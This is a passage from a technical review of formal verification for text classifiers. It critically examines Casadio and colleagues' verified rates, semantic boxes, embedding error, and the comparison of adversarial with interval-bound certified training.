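| Robot, word-level | adversarial, on word-level boxes | 92.37% | 45.12% |
| Medical, sentence-level | standard | 94.49% | 61.57% |
| Medical, sentence-level | sentence-level augmentation | 93.19% | 38.22% |
| Medical, sentence-level | adversarial, on epsilon-cubes | 95.04% | 66.22% |
| Medical, sentence-level | adversarial, on sentence-level boxes | 93.49% | 82.24% |

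Adversarial training on the matching boxes nearly quadrupled the verified rate on robot questions and raised the medical rate by about 21 points. It lowered test accuracy by about one point in both cases.

The result also holds beyond these two sets of boxes. Marabou checked eight sets of regions for each dataset, including a separate set for each type of character change. With three adversarially trained networks per dataset, the adversarially trained network had a higher rate than the standard one in all 48 comparisons. The sets overlap heavily, so these are far from 48 independent tests. The exact search over synonyms by Tomonari and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

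However, the regions all come from sentences in the training data, and adversarial training searches the same regions that the verifier later checks. The 45.12% therefore measures how well the network learned those regions, and its rate on regions around new questions could be lower. The paper reports 3,400 robot regions, which would be one for every positive sentence in the dataset, but its totals imply 2,890. For example, the smallest cubes have a volume of 10^−60 each and 2.89 × 10^−57 together.

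### Does augmentation lower the verified rate?

Casadio and colleagues conclude that data augmentation decreases verified rates. The medical results clearly support this, since both kinds of augmentation lowered Marabou's rate on all eight sets of regions, by 12 to 37 points.

The robot data do not fit this conclusion. Character-level augmentation raised Marabou's rate on seven of the eight sets, for example from 4.88% to 8.49% on character-level boxes and from 11.69% to 13.90% on word-level boxes. The rate fell only on epsilon-cubes, from 1.79% to 0.72%. Word-level augmentation changed no rate by more than 1.6 points.

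ERAN's results do match the general claim. It proved fewer robot boxes of every kind after either type of augmentation, but its rates were already so low for the standard network (at most 2.63%) that they are weak evidence about robustness. Marabou's results are better evidence. In those, augmentation helped slightly, had almost no effect or did a lot of harm, depending on the data and the rewording.

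The large drop on the medical data is surprising. The team reworded only positive sentences, which leaves almost six positive examples for every negative one in the medical training set, and the paper describes no reweighting to offset this. The imbalance should have biased the network towards the positive class, "medical", which would normally make positive boxes easier to verify.

Overfitting may be part of the explanation, though nobody has tested this. With character-level augmentation, the medical network reached 99.08% accuracy on its training data and 93.46% on test sentences, compared with 96.32% and 94.49% with standard training. A network that fits its examples very closely can have scores that change steeply between them, and the verifier has to cover all the points in between.

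### Is it the meaning of the boxes that helps?

Casadio and colleagues also ask why adversarial training works. They conclude that the knowledge of real rewordings built into the boxes is essential. They considered two other explanations, that the extra examples simply improve the decision boundary and that searching for adversarial points helps whatever region is searched.

If they are right, training on semantic boxes should clearly beat training on epsilon-cubes, which contain no information about wording. The table compares the two on each set of boxes for which the team trained a matching network.

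| Boxes | Marabou, trained on cubes | Marabou, trained on these boxes | ERAN, trained on cubes | ERAN, trained on these boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, word-level | 41.93% | 45.12% | 10.16% | 10.75% |
| Robot, character-level | 21.99% | 30.41% | 4.18% | 4.43% |
| Medical, character-level | 79.32% | 77.59% | 51.60% | 50.12% |
| Medical, sentence-level | 66.22% | 82.24% | 59.76% | 57.36% |

On the word-level robot boxes, cube training alone accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement over standard training, and on the character-level robot boxes it accounts for two thirds. On the character-level medical boxes, it does slightly better than training on the boxes themselves. Most of the benefit on these three sets seems to come from the adversarial search, while the semantic regions seem to contribute less, and less consistently.

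The sentence-level medical boxes are the only strong evidence for the paper's explanation, and Marabou's rate of 66.22% for the cube-trained network on these boxes is odd. It is 13 points lower than the 79.32% Marabou proved for the same network on the character-level boxes. For the other two adversarially trained medical networks, the rates on the two sets differ by about one point or less. ERAN's rate for the cube-trained network is higher on the sentence-level boxes (59.76%) than on the character-level ones (51.60%). The network may have a real weakness on sentence-level boxes that ERAN's looser bounds hide, but timeouts or a misprint could also produce this pattern.

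### When the verifier changes the ranking

On the sentence-level medical boxes, the cube-trained network scores higher than the one trained on sentence-level boxes with ERAN, at 59.76% against 57.36%, but lower with Marabou. The odd figure does not explain this reversal, because it also occurs on the other boxes. With ERAN, the cube-trained network scores higher on all eight medical sets, while with Marabou, the sentence-trained network scores higher on every set except the cubes.

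The two verifiers' rates can differ even if all their proofs are correct, because ERAN can prove a region robust only when its bounds are tight enough. Assuming Marabou also proved every region that ERAN did, ERAN proved about 90% of Marabou's regions for the cube-trained network on sentence-level boxes, but only 70% for the sentence-trained network. On the word-level robot boxes, it missed about three quarters of the regions Marabou proved for the adversarially trained network.

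A researcher who had only ERAN would therefore have recommended cube training for the medical filter. ERAN's rates are higher for networks that are easy to bound, which is useful if ERAN will certify the finished product but is not the same as robustness. The advantage of adversarial over standard training depends less on the choice of verifier. It also appears with ERAN on every set of semantic boxes, though it is much smaller in absolute terms on the robot data, where the rate on word-level boxes rises from 1.80% to 10.75%.

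### A tilt towards "positive"

Every region in the experiment belongs to the positive class, so a bias towards predicting "positive" can raise the verified rate. Test accuracy rules out a network that always predicts "positive", but not one with a weaker bias. Increasing the positive score by a constant raises the margin at every point of every region, so it can raise the verified rate but not lower it, even without adversarial training.

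The training method encourages a bias towards the positive class. Casadio and colleagues draw boxes only around positive sentences, so the adversarial search pushes the decision boundary away from them and towards the negative ones.

On robot questions, adversarial training lowered precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) from 95.68% to 84.97% and raised recall (the share of positive sentences that the network recognises) from 91.29% to 98.63%. The team reports these figures for a second set of networks, for which the boxes combine character-level and word-level changes with paraphrases written by Vicuna, an open chatbot model.

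For every 1,000 robot questions in the test data, the standard network misses 87 and wrongly flags about 41 other sentences. The adversarially trained network misses 14 and wrongly flags about 175. If the test set contains as many negative sentences as robot questions, the adversarially trained network's overall accuracy is about 90.6%, three points below the standard network's.

Casadio and colleagues accept this trade-off because they regard a missed question as the worse error. That is reasonable for this filter, but it makes the verified rates harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to give positive answers. The adversarially trained network recognised more of the reworded test questions, with a recall of 94.66% against 71.86% for the standard network. But a network can also raise its recall by lowering its threshold for a positive answer,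 so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning to recognise rewordings.

The results look better on the medical data, where precision fell only from 95.23% to 93.35% while recall rose from 93.25% to 97.36%. For every 1,000 medical queries, missed queries fell from 68 to 26 and false alarms rose from 47 to 69.

A footnote in both the preprint and the journal version of the paper swaps the definitions of precision and recall. The main text uses the usual meanings, for instance when it associates higher recall with fewer false negatives. The numbers also fit the usual meanings slightly better. With a balanced test set, they imply an accuracy of 93.6% for the standard robot network under the usual definitions and 93.3% under the swapped ones, and the reported accuracy is 93.57%.

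To test how much the tilt contributes, a researcher could add a constant to the standard network's positive score until its false-alarm rate matches that of the adversarially trained network, and then run Marabou on both. This changes only one number in the last layer, so it needs no retraining. Boxes around negative sentences would also help. Casadio and colleagues leave them out because the negative class has no common meaning. That is a good reason not to draw one box around the whole class, but it doesn't apply to a box around one negative sentence and its variants.

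### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing networks requires, at a minimum, that the verifier check the same regions for each one. The main tables in Casadio and colleagues' paper meet this requirement, but a later table does not. That table lists a verified rate of 15.92% for a robot network trained on all variants and 21.89% for one trained after a filter had removed variants far from the original sentence. Marabou checked the first network on the unfiltered boxes and the second on the filtered ones. The reported volume of the unfiltered boxes is about 750,000 times that of the filtered ones, so the two rates cannot show which network is more robust. The standard network's rate of 2.56% was also measured on the filtered boxes, so it can be compared with the 21.89%.

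The time limit can affect the results even for a complete verifier, and the paper does not state one. On the sentence-level medical boxes, Marabou proved 82.24% robust for the adversarially trained network, while α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% for the same network. If both tools are sound, Marabou must have left at least 6% of the boxes undecided even though they were robust.

Undecided regions could bias the comparison in favour of one training method. If adversarial training leaves fewer ReLUs undecided within a box, proofs finish sooner, and the verified rate rises even where robustness has not changed. The published tables report only the proofs, but the number of counterexamples could show whether robustness differs. If Marabou found counterexamples in 80% of the standard network's word-level boxes, for example, at most 20% of those boxes could be robust, so the 45.12% proved robust for the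 adversarially trained network would show a real difference. If it found them in only 40%, up to 60% could be robust, and the question would remain open.

Results also vary with the random seed. The team trained the networks five times and reports that test accuracy varied by a few tenths of a point, but does not report how much the verified rates varied. Those rates could vary much more, because a small change in the weights can create a counterexample in a region without affecting any test sentence. The seed is very unlikely to explain the 33-point difference between adversarial and standard training, but it might explain the three-point difference between word-level boxes and cubes.

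The networks should also have similar accuracy, or the comparison should report the trade-off between accuracy and proven robustness. On the medical data, test accuracy was 95.04% with cube training and 93.49% with sentence-level training. Which network is better then depends on how much accuracy a designer would give up for more proofs.

### Later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison independently. The robot figures in the journal version are identical to those Casadio and colleagues published with ANTONIO in 2023, so the two papers report the same experiment.

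The method itself has spread beyond text. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, combine the search inside a box with arbitrary logical requirements on the network's output. Training minimises

λ · L + (1 − λ) · max over x in S of P(x)

where L is the ordinary prediction loss, P(x) is a penalty for violating the requirement at x, and λ sets the balance between them. The requirement need not name a single correct class. For a collision-avoidance network, it could allow any advice except "clear of conflict". They tested the framework on handwritten digits and a controller for a glider drone, so it adds no evidence about text classifiers.

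*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses formal certificates of fairness to compare two text classifiers. One is trained conventionally, and the other is also trained on three extra versions of each positive sentence, made by replacing words with synonyms. The paper calls this adversarial training, but the researchers created the examples before training started, so it is data augmentation in the sense used here. Both models have the same embedding layers, which is a useful control, but the researchers chose layers that gave the conventional model a fairness score of zero. The other model could only match or improve on that score, so the test could not have detected the kind of harm that augmentation did on the medical data.

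Kezins and colleagues adapted ANTONIO's boxes to their toxicity filters but did not vary the training method, so their results do not show how standard and adversarially trained classifiers compare.

The team's most widely used contribution may be SafeNLP, the benchmark it built with ANTONIO for the annual verification competition. The competition runs many tools on fixed networks, so it does not compare training methods, but it publishes the verdict and running time for individual questions. Ladner and colleagues (2026) list one SafeNLP property that twelve of the thirteen tools proved, in between 0.09 and 10.9 seconds. Other questions are harder, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports one that only three of seven tools answered. If a typical box took one second, checking 2,890 word-level boxes on each of six robot networks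 would take about five hours. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and counting the counterexamples therefore looks feasible.

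## Whether verified regions contain sentences with the right meaning

A high verified rate is useful only if the verified regions contain sentences that people might type and those sentences belong to the class that the proof assigns to them. The embedding gap puts both conditions in doubt. No reliable method turns a vector back into a sentence, so nobody can read the sentences that a region contains.

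Most vectors are not the embedding of any sentence. Even if each of the 384 coordinates had only two possible values, there would be about 10^115 vectors, far more than the roughly 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. A more serious problem arises if the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. When Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the embedding of that sentence lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it.

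### The first attempt, with very large regions

This line of work began with a more ambitious attempt by Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, to enclose all questions about identity in one or a few regions and verify those. They first considered the convex hull of the 1,904 positive training sentences, the smallest convex shape that contains them, but it required far too much computation in 384 dimensions, so they used boxes instead. A rotated box around all the positive training sentences contained 54.9% of the positive test sentences and only 0.78% of the negative ones. After they shrank it to exclude every negative training sentence, it still contained 39.5% of the positive test sentences and none of the negative ones.

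The boxes therefore described the class fairly well, but ERAN could not verify any of them in the full 384 dimensions. The largest cubes it could verify had an epsilon of 0.001, while the nearest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart, so such a cube would rarely contain a second sentence. The reported volume of the boxes, about 10^−319, corresponds to an average side of roughly 0.15, about 74 times the side of the verified cubes.

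Reducing the embeddings to 30 dimensions allowed ERAN to verify two boxes, one with six sentences and one with three, but only for networks trained for robustness. The three sentences were "who am i chatting with?", the same question without its question mark, and a version with "with" misspelled. Casadio and colleagues left open whether anyone could check that an arbitrary region contains meaningful sentences. Their later work instead measures the share of known rewordings that a set of regions contains.

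### How many new rewordings the regions contain

Let V be the embeddings of a set of rewordings that played no part in building the regions S_1 to S_l. Generalisability is the share of V that lies in at least one region:

generalisability = |V ∩ (S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|

Suppose V contains ten rewordings. One box contains three of them and another contains two, one of which is also in the first box. Together, the boxes contain four different rewordings, so generalisability is 40%.

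A rewording is inside a box only if all its coordinates are within the box's limits. If each of 30 coordinates independently had a 97% chance of this, only about 40% of rewordings would be inside.

Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 rewordings of the robot questions and 11,209 rewordings of the medical queries. The table combines their results with the verified rates for standard training.

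| Data | Regions | Average volume | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cubes, epsilon 0.005 | 10^−60 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot | cubes, epsilon 0.05 | 10^−30 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot | word-level boxes | 1.3 × 10^−30 | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot | one box for the class, shrunk | 7.6 × 10^−11 | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |
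| Medical | cubes, epsilon 0.005 | 10^−60 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical | cubes, epsilon 0.05 | 10^−30 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical | sentence-level boxes | 2.0 × 10^−28 | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical | one box for the class, shrunk | 2.6 × 10^−9 | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but almost useless, because they contain so few rewordings. On the robot data they contain 2,821, fewer than one per cube on average, and on the medical data 989 cubes contain ten. Cubes ten times as wide contain many more rewordings, but ERAN can verify almost none of these cubes. Marabou does better on them, so ERAN's loose bounds explain part of the drop.

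The word-level boxes have a higher verified rate and contain more rewordings than the wider robot cubes. The single shrunk box is 19 orders of magnitude larger but contains only three percentage points more of them. Casadio and colleagues conclude that semantic regions do better on both measures.

The medical data support only half of this conclusion. The sentence-level boxes have 200 times the volume of the wider cubes but contain only 28 more of the 11,209 rewordings. Their clear advantage is a higher verified rate.

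Even the word-level boxes' advantage on the robot data may be partly an artefact of duplicates. The boxes and the test set come from the same kinds of word change, and the paper doesn't mention removing sentences that appear in both. Changing the tense of a sentence with one verb, for example, gives the same result every time, and that result lies in the box because it was used to build it. The boxes are built from about 17,000 word-level variants, equal to 12% of the test set, which is more than their nine-point advantage over the cubes.

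The 47.67% also includes rewordings in boxes that Marabou did not verify. With standard training, Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes, so proofs probably cover a much smaller share of the rewordings.

### Whether the rewordings keep their meaning

A rewording counts towards generalisability on the assumption that it belongs to the same class as the original sentence. To test this, Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences, 160 from the robot data and 130 from the medical data. The annotators rated grammar and similarity of meaning, and decided whether the original label was still correct. The table gives the share of pairs for which each annotator accepted the label.

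| Data | Rewording | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | character and word rules | 88% | 85% |
| Robot | Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical | character and word rules | 90% | 98% |
| Medical | Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

On the robot data, the annotators judged the label wrong for 20% and 24% of Vicuna's rewordings, compared with 1% and 5% of the rule-based ones. On the medical data, they rarely judged a label wrong and were unsure about most of the pairs they did not accept.

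The annotators often disagreed about which pairs had lost their label. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was only 0.29, where 1 means identical ratings and values near 0 mean almost no agreement. This figure may understate their agreement, because answers were coded as 1 for "correct", 2 for "incorrect" and 3 for "unsure", so the correlation treats "unsure" as further from "correct" than "incorrect" is. The totals imply that both annotators accepted the label for at least 206 of the 290 pairs. Agreement on grammar was also low, at 0.43, partly because only one annotator counted spelling mistakes as grammatical errors.

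A small change in wording can make the original label wrong. One question asking whether a chatbot is a robot ends with "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", and its rewording ends with "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators found the two very similar in meaning but rejected the label for the rewording, because it no longer asks about the chatbot.

Vicuna's medical rewordings failed in other ways. It turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!", and "Where did my period go??" into a request for help finding a lost object. It also added a claim about low blood sugar to a question about headaches after eating too little. These sentences may still count as medical, but a box drawn around them does not represent what patients write.

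The failures matter because a box contains every rewording used to build it. In the Vicuna experiments, each robot box includes about four of Vicuna's rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 20% chance of changing class, 59% of the boxes (1 − 0.8^4) would contain at least one sentence with the wrong meaning. The true share is probably lower, because failures are likely to cluster around sentences that are hard to rephrase, but even with perfect clustering it would be 20%.

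### Filtering by cosine similarity

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings automatically. They kept a rewording only if its embedding w and the original's embedding v had a cosine similarity above 0.6:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the vectors, not on their lengths. It is 24/25 = 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3).

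For robot questions, the filter with Sentence-BERT kept 67% of Vicuna's rewordings, 88% of the character-level changes and 99% of the word-level changes. It removed typos, which a human reader barely notices, more often than deleted words or added negations, so it may not be a reliable test of meaning. The filter also relies on the encoder whose mistakes it is supposed to catch, so it will keep a sentence with a different meaning if the encoder places that sentence close to the original.

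Filtering still helped. The number of robot rewordings inside verified boxes rose from 8,361 to 9,530 out of the same 44,013, even though the filtered boxes were far smaller. It is unknown whether the filter removed the right sentences. The paper does not report applying it to the 290 annotated pairs, which would be an easy check.

### Sentences of the wrong class inside verified boxes

Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from another class. If V⁻ is a set of embeddings of such sentences, then

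embedding error = (1/l) · Σ I(V⁻ ∩ S_i is not empty)

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If one of 200 boxes contains three wrong sentences and another contains one, the embedding error is 2/200 = 1%. The number of wrong sentences in a box makes no difference.

Casadio and colleagues measured this for three encoders: Sentence-BERT, with 22 million parameters, and two versions of S-GPT, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. They built the boxes from character-level, word-level and Vicuna rewordings combined, and verified them with Marabou. They compared filtered and unfiltered boxes only for Sentence-BERT.

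| Data | Encoder | Training | Verified rate | Rewordings in verified boxes | Embedding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Sentence-BERT | standard | 2.56% | 2.85% | 0.03% |
| Robot | Sentence-BERT | adversarial, unfiltered | 15.92% | 19.00% | 0.03% |
| Robot | Sentence-BERT | adversarial, filtered | 21.89% | 21.65% | 0.09% |
| Robot | S-GPT 1.3B | standard | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0 |
| Robot | S-GPT 1.3B | adversarial | 11.27% | 12.80% | 0.06% |
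| Robot | S-GPT 2.7B | standard | 0.35% | 0.42% | 0 |
| Robot | S-GPT 2.7B | adversarial | 11.63% | 13.52% | 0.03% |
| Medical | Sentence-BERT | standard | 58.71% | 58.82% | 0 |
| Medical | Sentence-BERT | adversarial, unfiltered | 70.61% | 70.05% | 0 |
| Medical | Sentence-BERT | adversarial, filtered | 73.47% | 70.60% | 0 |
| Medical | S-GPT 1.3B | standard | 11.02% | 13.47% | 0 |
| Medical | S-GPT 1.3B | adversarial | 20.19% | 20.17% | 0 |
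| Medical | S-GPT 2.7B | standard | 13.44% | 16.03% | 0 |
| Medical | S-GPT 2.7B | adversarial | 24.92% | 25.48% | 0 |

Adversarial training raised the verified rate with every encoder, but the larger encoders did much worse than Sentence-BERT. Casadio and colleagues point to volume, since the S-GPT boxes are 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger, which in 30 dimensions means sides about 54 to 68 times as long. Volume alone can't explain the lower rates, because dividing every S-GPT coordinate by 60 and multiplying the network's first-layer weights by 60 would remove most of the size difference without changing any score. The verified rate depends on how far rewordings spread relative to the distance between the classes.

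Model size may not be the cause either, because the 2.7-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 1.3-billion one. S-GPT also seems poorly suited to the robot task. After adversarial training with the larger version, the classifier recognised 99.8% of robot questions, but its precision fell to 60%, so it wrongly flagged about 660 other sentences for every 1,000 robot questions in the test data.

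The column for rewordings in verified boxes, which the paper calls generalisability, should be read differently from the earlier figures because it apparently counts the same rewordings that the team used to build the boxes. The robot total of 44,013 is exactly the number of rewordings that the team generated for the positive sentences, and the medical total matches in the same way. A verified box contains its own rewordings unless the filter removed them, so the column mostly repeats the verified rate. For the unfiltered robot boxes, the two rates differ by three points, probably because rewordings of other sentences also fell inside.

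### What the low embedding error can show

The highest embedding error is 0.09%, or three boxes out of 3,400. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but does not seem severe. The percentage is calculated over all boxes, but the count apparently includes only verified ones, because the number of wrong sentences differs between networks even where the boxes are the same. Marabou verified 21.89% of the boxes, or about 744, so the error among verified boxes is about 0.4%. For standard training with Sentence-BERT, it is one in about 87, or 1.1%. These rates are still low, but the test would miss errors for several reasons.

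Checking only verified boxes misses many negative sentences. If a box contains a negative sentence that the network classifies correctly, a sound verifier can't prove the box robust, because that sentence is a counterexample. The measure can therefore find only negative sentences that the network misclassifies. The number of unverified boxes that contain negative sentences is not reported.

The opposing sentences are also a narrow sample, because they are rewordings of negative sentences from the same dataset, made with the same three methods. A user could ask "Is your boss a robot?" or "Do you like talking to humans?", and near misses like these, written deliberately by people, would be a much harder test. On the medical data, the negative class consists of unrelated Reddit questions, so an error of zero may mainly reflect how different the two classes are.

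A rewording of a positive sentence doesn't count as an error even if it loses the original meaning. If Vicuna's question about taking pleasure in conversation fell in a verified box, it would raise generalisability and leave embedding error at zero. The annotators' results suggest that rewordings lose the original meaning far more often than one time in a thousand.

Some of the recorded errors may instead be problems with the labels. The robot dataset labels "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, but a program that changes word order could easily produce something similar from a positive question. Other errors came from short questions such as "Are you a liar", which differ from "Are you a robot?" by one word.

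### Proofs about vectors and claims about language

These results support the basic objection that a proof about vectors is not a proof about language. Casadio and colleagues accept this premise and point out that a verifier can prove a region robust even when examples show that the region contains sentences of the wrong class. They see no contradiction, because the proof concerns the network's output and not the meaning of the text.

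They reply that the gap can be measured and reduced. No program can compute similarity of meaning in general, so no encoder can be perfect. Other fields have the same difficulty; for example, a cube around a picture can contain images that nobody would recognise. They therefore want every study to report volume, generalisability and embedding error alongside the verified rate. To improve these figures, they use semantic boxes, filtering and a suitable encoder.

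The measures are worth reporting because without them the smallest cubes would look like the best regions. But a designer can prove only the statement about vectors. The statement about sentences is an estimate from a sample, so it has the same weakness as the tests that verification was meant to improve on. The estimate is limited by the quality of the rewordings and opposing sentences it uses.

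The consequences of a verified box containing a sentence with the wrong meaning also depend on the class. If the box represents questions that a chatbot must not answer freely, the result is a needless refusal, but if it represents safe questions, a dangerous question could be certified as safe. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the critical class.

They also suggest running the verified boxes and the classifier together as a filter. Adding the boxes can't detect any positives that the classifier misses, because the classifier already gives the positive label to every vector in a verified box. The boxes could only show which answers are covered by a proof.

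### Tighter shapes and better tests of meaning

Casadio and colleagues regard the convex hull of a sentence and its rewordings as the ideal region, but computing it requires too much computation. They tested zonotopes as a compromise, using the incomplete verifier CORA. On the medical data, CORA verified 55.73% of the zonotopes and 29.10% of the corresponding boxes. Casadio and colleagues did not report how many new rewordings the zonotopes contained.

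That omission matters because a tighter shape can lose the sentences that make a region useful. The convex hull of seven points has at most six dimensions, so it has zero volume in a 30-dimensional space, and a new rewording would almost never fall exactly inside it. Verifying such a hull would not require computing its surface, because the solver could define the input as a weighted average of the seven embeddings, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. These constraints are all linear. The competition's new specification format, which Ladner and colleagues describe, can express them, but the previous format could not. To be useful, the hull would need added thickness, and choosing how much would bring back the trade-off between covering more sentences and being able to prove the region robust.

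Kezins and colleagues (2026) tested their regions for toxicity filters on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the regions. For the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, a single box drawn around 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of the new harmful ones. Using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it excluded only 56% of the harmless prompts by the paper's definition. Large regions can therefore contain many sentences with the wrong meaning.

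They also found that some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes scored as low as 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. So at least some of the failures inside the boxes correspond to real text, even though the computed counterexamples don't translate back into prompts. As an alternative to boxes, they fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the harmful prompts. For Llama, the dense part of this mixture contained up to 97% of the new harmful prompts. The mixture gives a weaker guarantee than a box, because the guarantee is a probability over the fitted distribution and doesn't cover every point of a region.

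Other recent work concentrates on the encoder. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) compares two finite lists of edits to a text x, harmless ones and ones that change its meaning. R_inv is the largest distance that any harmless edit moves the embedding, and R_sig is the smallest distance that any meaning-changing edit moves it. The selective gap is

Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv²

If harmless edits move the embedding by at most 0.3 and meaning-changing edits move it by at least 0.5, the gap between the squared distances is 0.5² − 0.3² = 0.16. A ball of radius 0.4 then contains every listed harmless edit and no listed meaning-changing edit. If adding "not" moves the embedding by only 0.2, the gap is negative, and no ball around x can separate the two lists. This test is stricter than embedding error because it deliberately includes small edits that change the meaning, but it still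 covers only the edits that someone listed.

A language model that judges whether one text follows from another may filter rewordings better than cosine similarity. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested such a model on whether a statement belongs to the content of a given sentence and reports an accuracy of 92.8%. Purely geometric measures could not do the task reliably. The model made more mistakes when background knowledge mattered, accepting 43% of the false matches of the form "X is a …". Nobody seems to have used such a model to select the rewordings for a verified region.

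*Label Forensics* (2025) works in the opposite direction, from a classifier's label to representative sentences, and estimates how far around each sentence the label stays the same. This doesn't prove anything about the points in between, but it produces sentences a person can read, unlike a box of vectors.

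## Training with interval bounds, and how it compares with adversarial training

In the studies so far, researchers trained a classifier first and then ran a verifier on the finished network. Certified training instead runs a fast, incomplete verifier at every training step and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights until the verifier's bounds are tight enough to prove robustness. The verifier is usually interval arithmetic, known in this setting as interval bound propagation. Its bounds are loose, but computing them takes about as long as running the network twice, and training can tighten them.

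Two teams brought this method to text classification in 2019. Their classifiers look up each word or character in a table of vectors, so a proof covers every sentence an attacker can write with the permitted substitutions.

### Enclosing the substitutions

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) draw a box around the vectors of each word and its substitutes. Together, the boxes cover every combination of substitutions. The median film review in their test has about 10^31 such combinations.

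Boxes work badly when the attacker may change only a few symbols. If every character can have a typo, a set of boxes also covers the sentence in which all the characters are wrong. At DeepMind, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore used a simplex, a shape whose corners are the original sentence x₀ and one point for each possible single substitution. If a substitution moves the embedding by d, its corner for up to δ substitutions is

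x₀ + δ·d

This shape also contains the sentences with several substitutions. For δ = 2, a sentence with the changes d₁ and d₂ lies halfway between two corners:

x₀ + d₁ + d₂ = ½(x₀ + 2d₁) + ½(x₀ + 2d₂)

Suppose a neuron adds up one number per character, and a typo can raise a character's number by at most 0.1. In a sentence of 50 characters, the sum can rise by 5 within the boxes, but by only 0.3 within the simplex for three typos. Each first-layer neuron takes its lowest and highest values at corners of the simplex, so the program runs the corners through the first layer and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

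### The worst-case loss

The last layer yields a lower and an upper limit for each class's score. The most pessimistic combination gives the right class its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. Certified training minimises

(1 − w) · ℓ(scores of the original) + w · ℓ(most pessimistic scores)

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a positive review scores 1.8 for "positive" and −0.2 for "negative", and the limits allow "positive" to fall to 0.5 and "negative" to rise to 0.8. The ordinary loss is 0.13 and the pessimistic loss is 0.85. With w = 0.75, the total is 0.67, so most of the pressure on the weights comes from the bounds.

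An untrained network's bounds are so loose that the second term would far outweigh the first. Huang and colleagues therefore start with w = 0 and raise it steadily to 0.75. Jia and colleagues also raise w, while growing each box from a single point to its full size. When they used full-size boxes from the start, the verified rate of one network fell by five points, but holding w constant did no harm.

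The search in adversarial training can underestimate the true worst loss. The pessimistic loss computed from interval bounds is never lower than the true worst loss, but it can be much higher.

### Four training methods on the same data

Huang and colleagues compared standard training, data augmentation, adversarial training and certified training on the same small convolutional networks. The networks classified film-review sentences from SST into two classes and news articles from AG News into four. Word-level attacks could swap up to three words for synonyms from a paraphrase database. Character-level attacks could replace up to three characters on SST, or two on AG News, with their neighbours on the keyboard.

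Both the attack and the adversarial training used HotFlip, which chooses substitutions using gradients. Huang and colleagues also ran the networks on every permitted variant, up to 1.4 million for one sentence, so the last column is exact.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against HotFlip | Correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | standard | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
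| SST, characters | augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| SST, characters | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, characters | certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, words | standard | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, words | augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| SST, words | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, words | certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, characters | standard | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
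| AG News, characters | augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| AG News, characters | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, characters | certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

For typos on SST, adversarial training made the network resistant mainly to the HotFlip attack. It does slightly better than certified training under that attack, but for about two thirds of the sentences that survived it, the network fails on some other variant. For example, the single typo in "you' ve sern them a million times" changes the prediction from negative to positive.

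For synonyms, certified training beats adversarial training by only 1.9 points, or about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. Each sentence in this test has at most 5,136 synonym variants, so a search has a much better chance of finding the harmful ones.

Huang and colleagues also used the exhaustive check to judge how tight the interval bounds were. For the networks with certified training, the bounds proved nearly as many sentences robust as the full enumeration did, but for the others they were very loose.

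### Long reviews and many synonyms

Jia and colleagues allowed an attacker to replace every word, choosing from up to eight substitutes for each. They found the substitutes using word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart, then used a language model to remove those that made the text too unlikely. They tested sentiment classification on IMDB reviews and natural language inference on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

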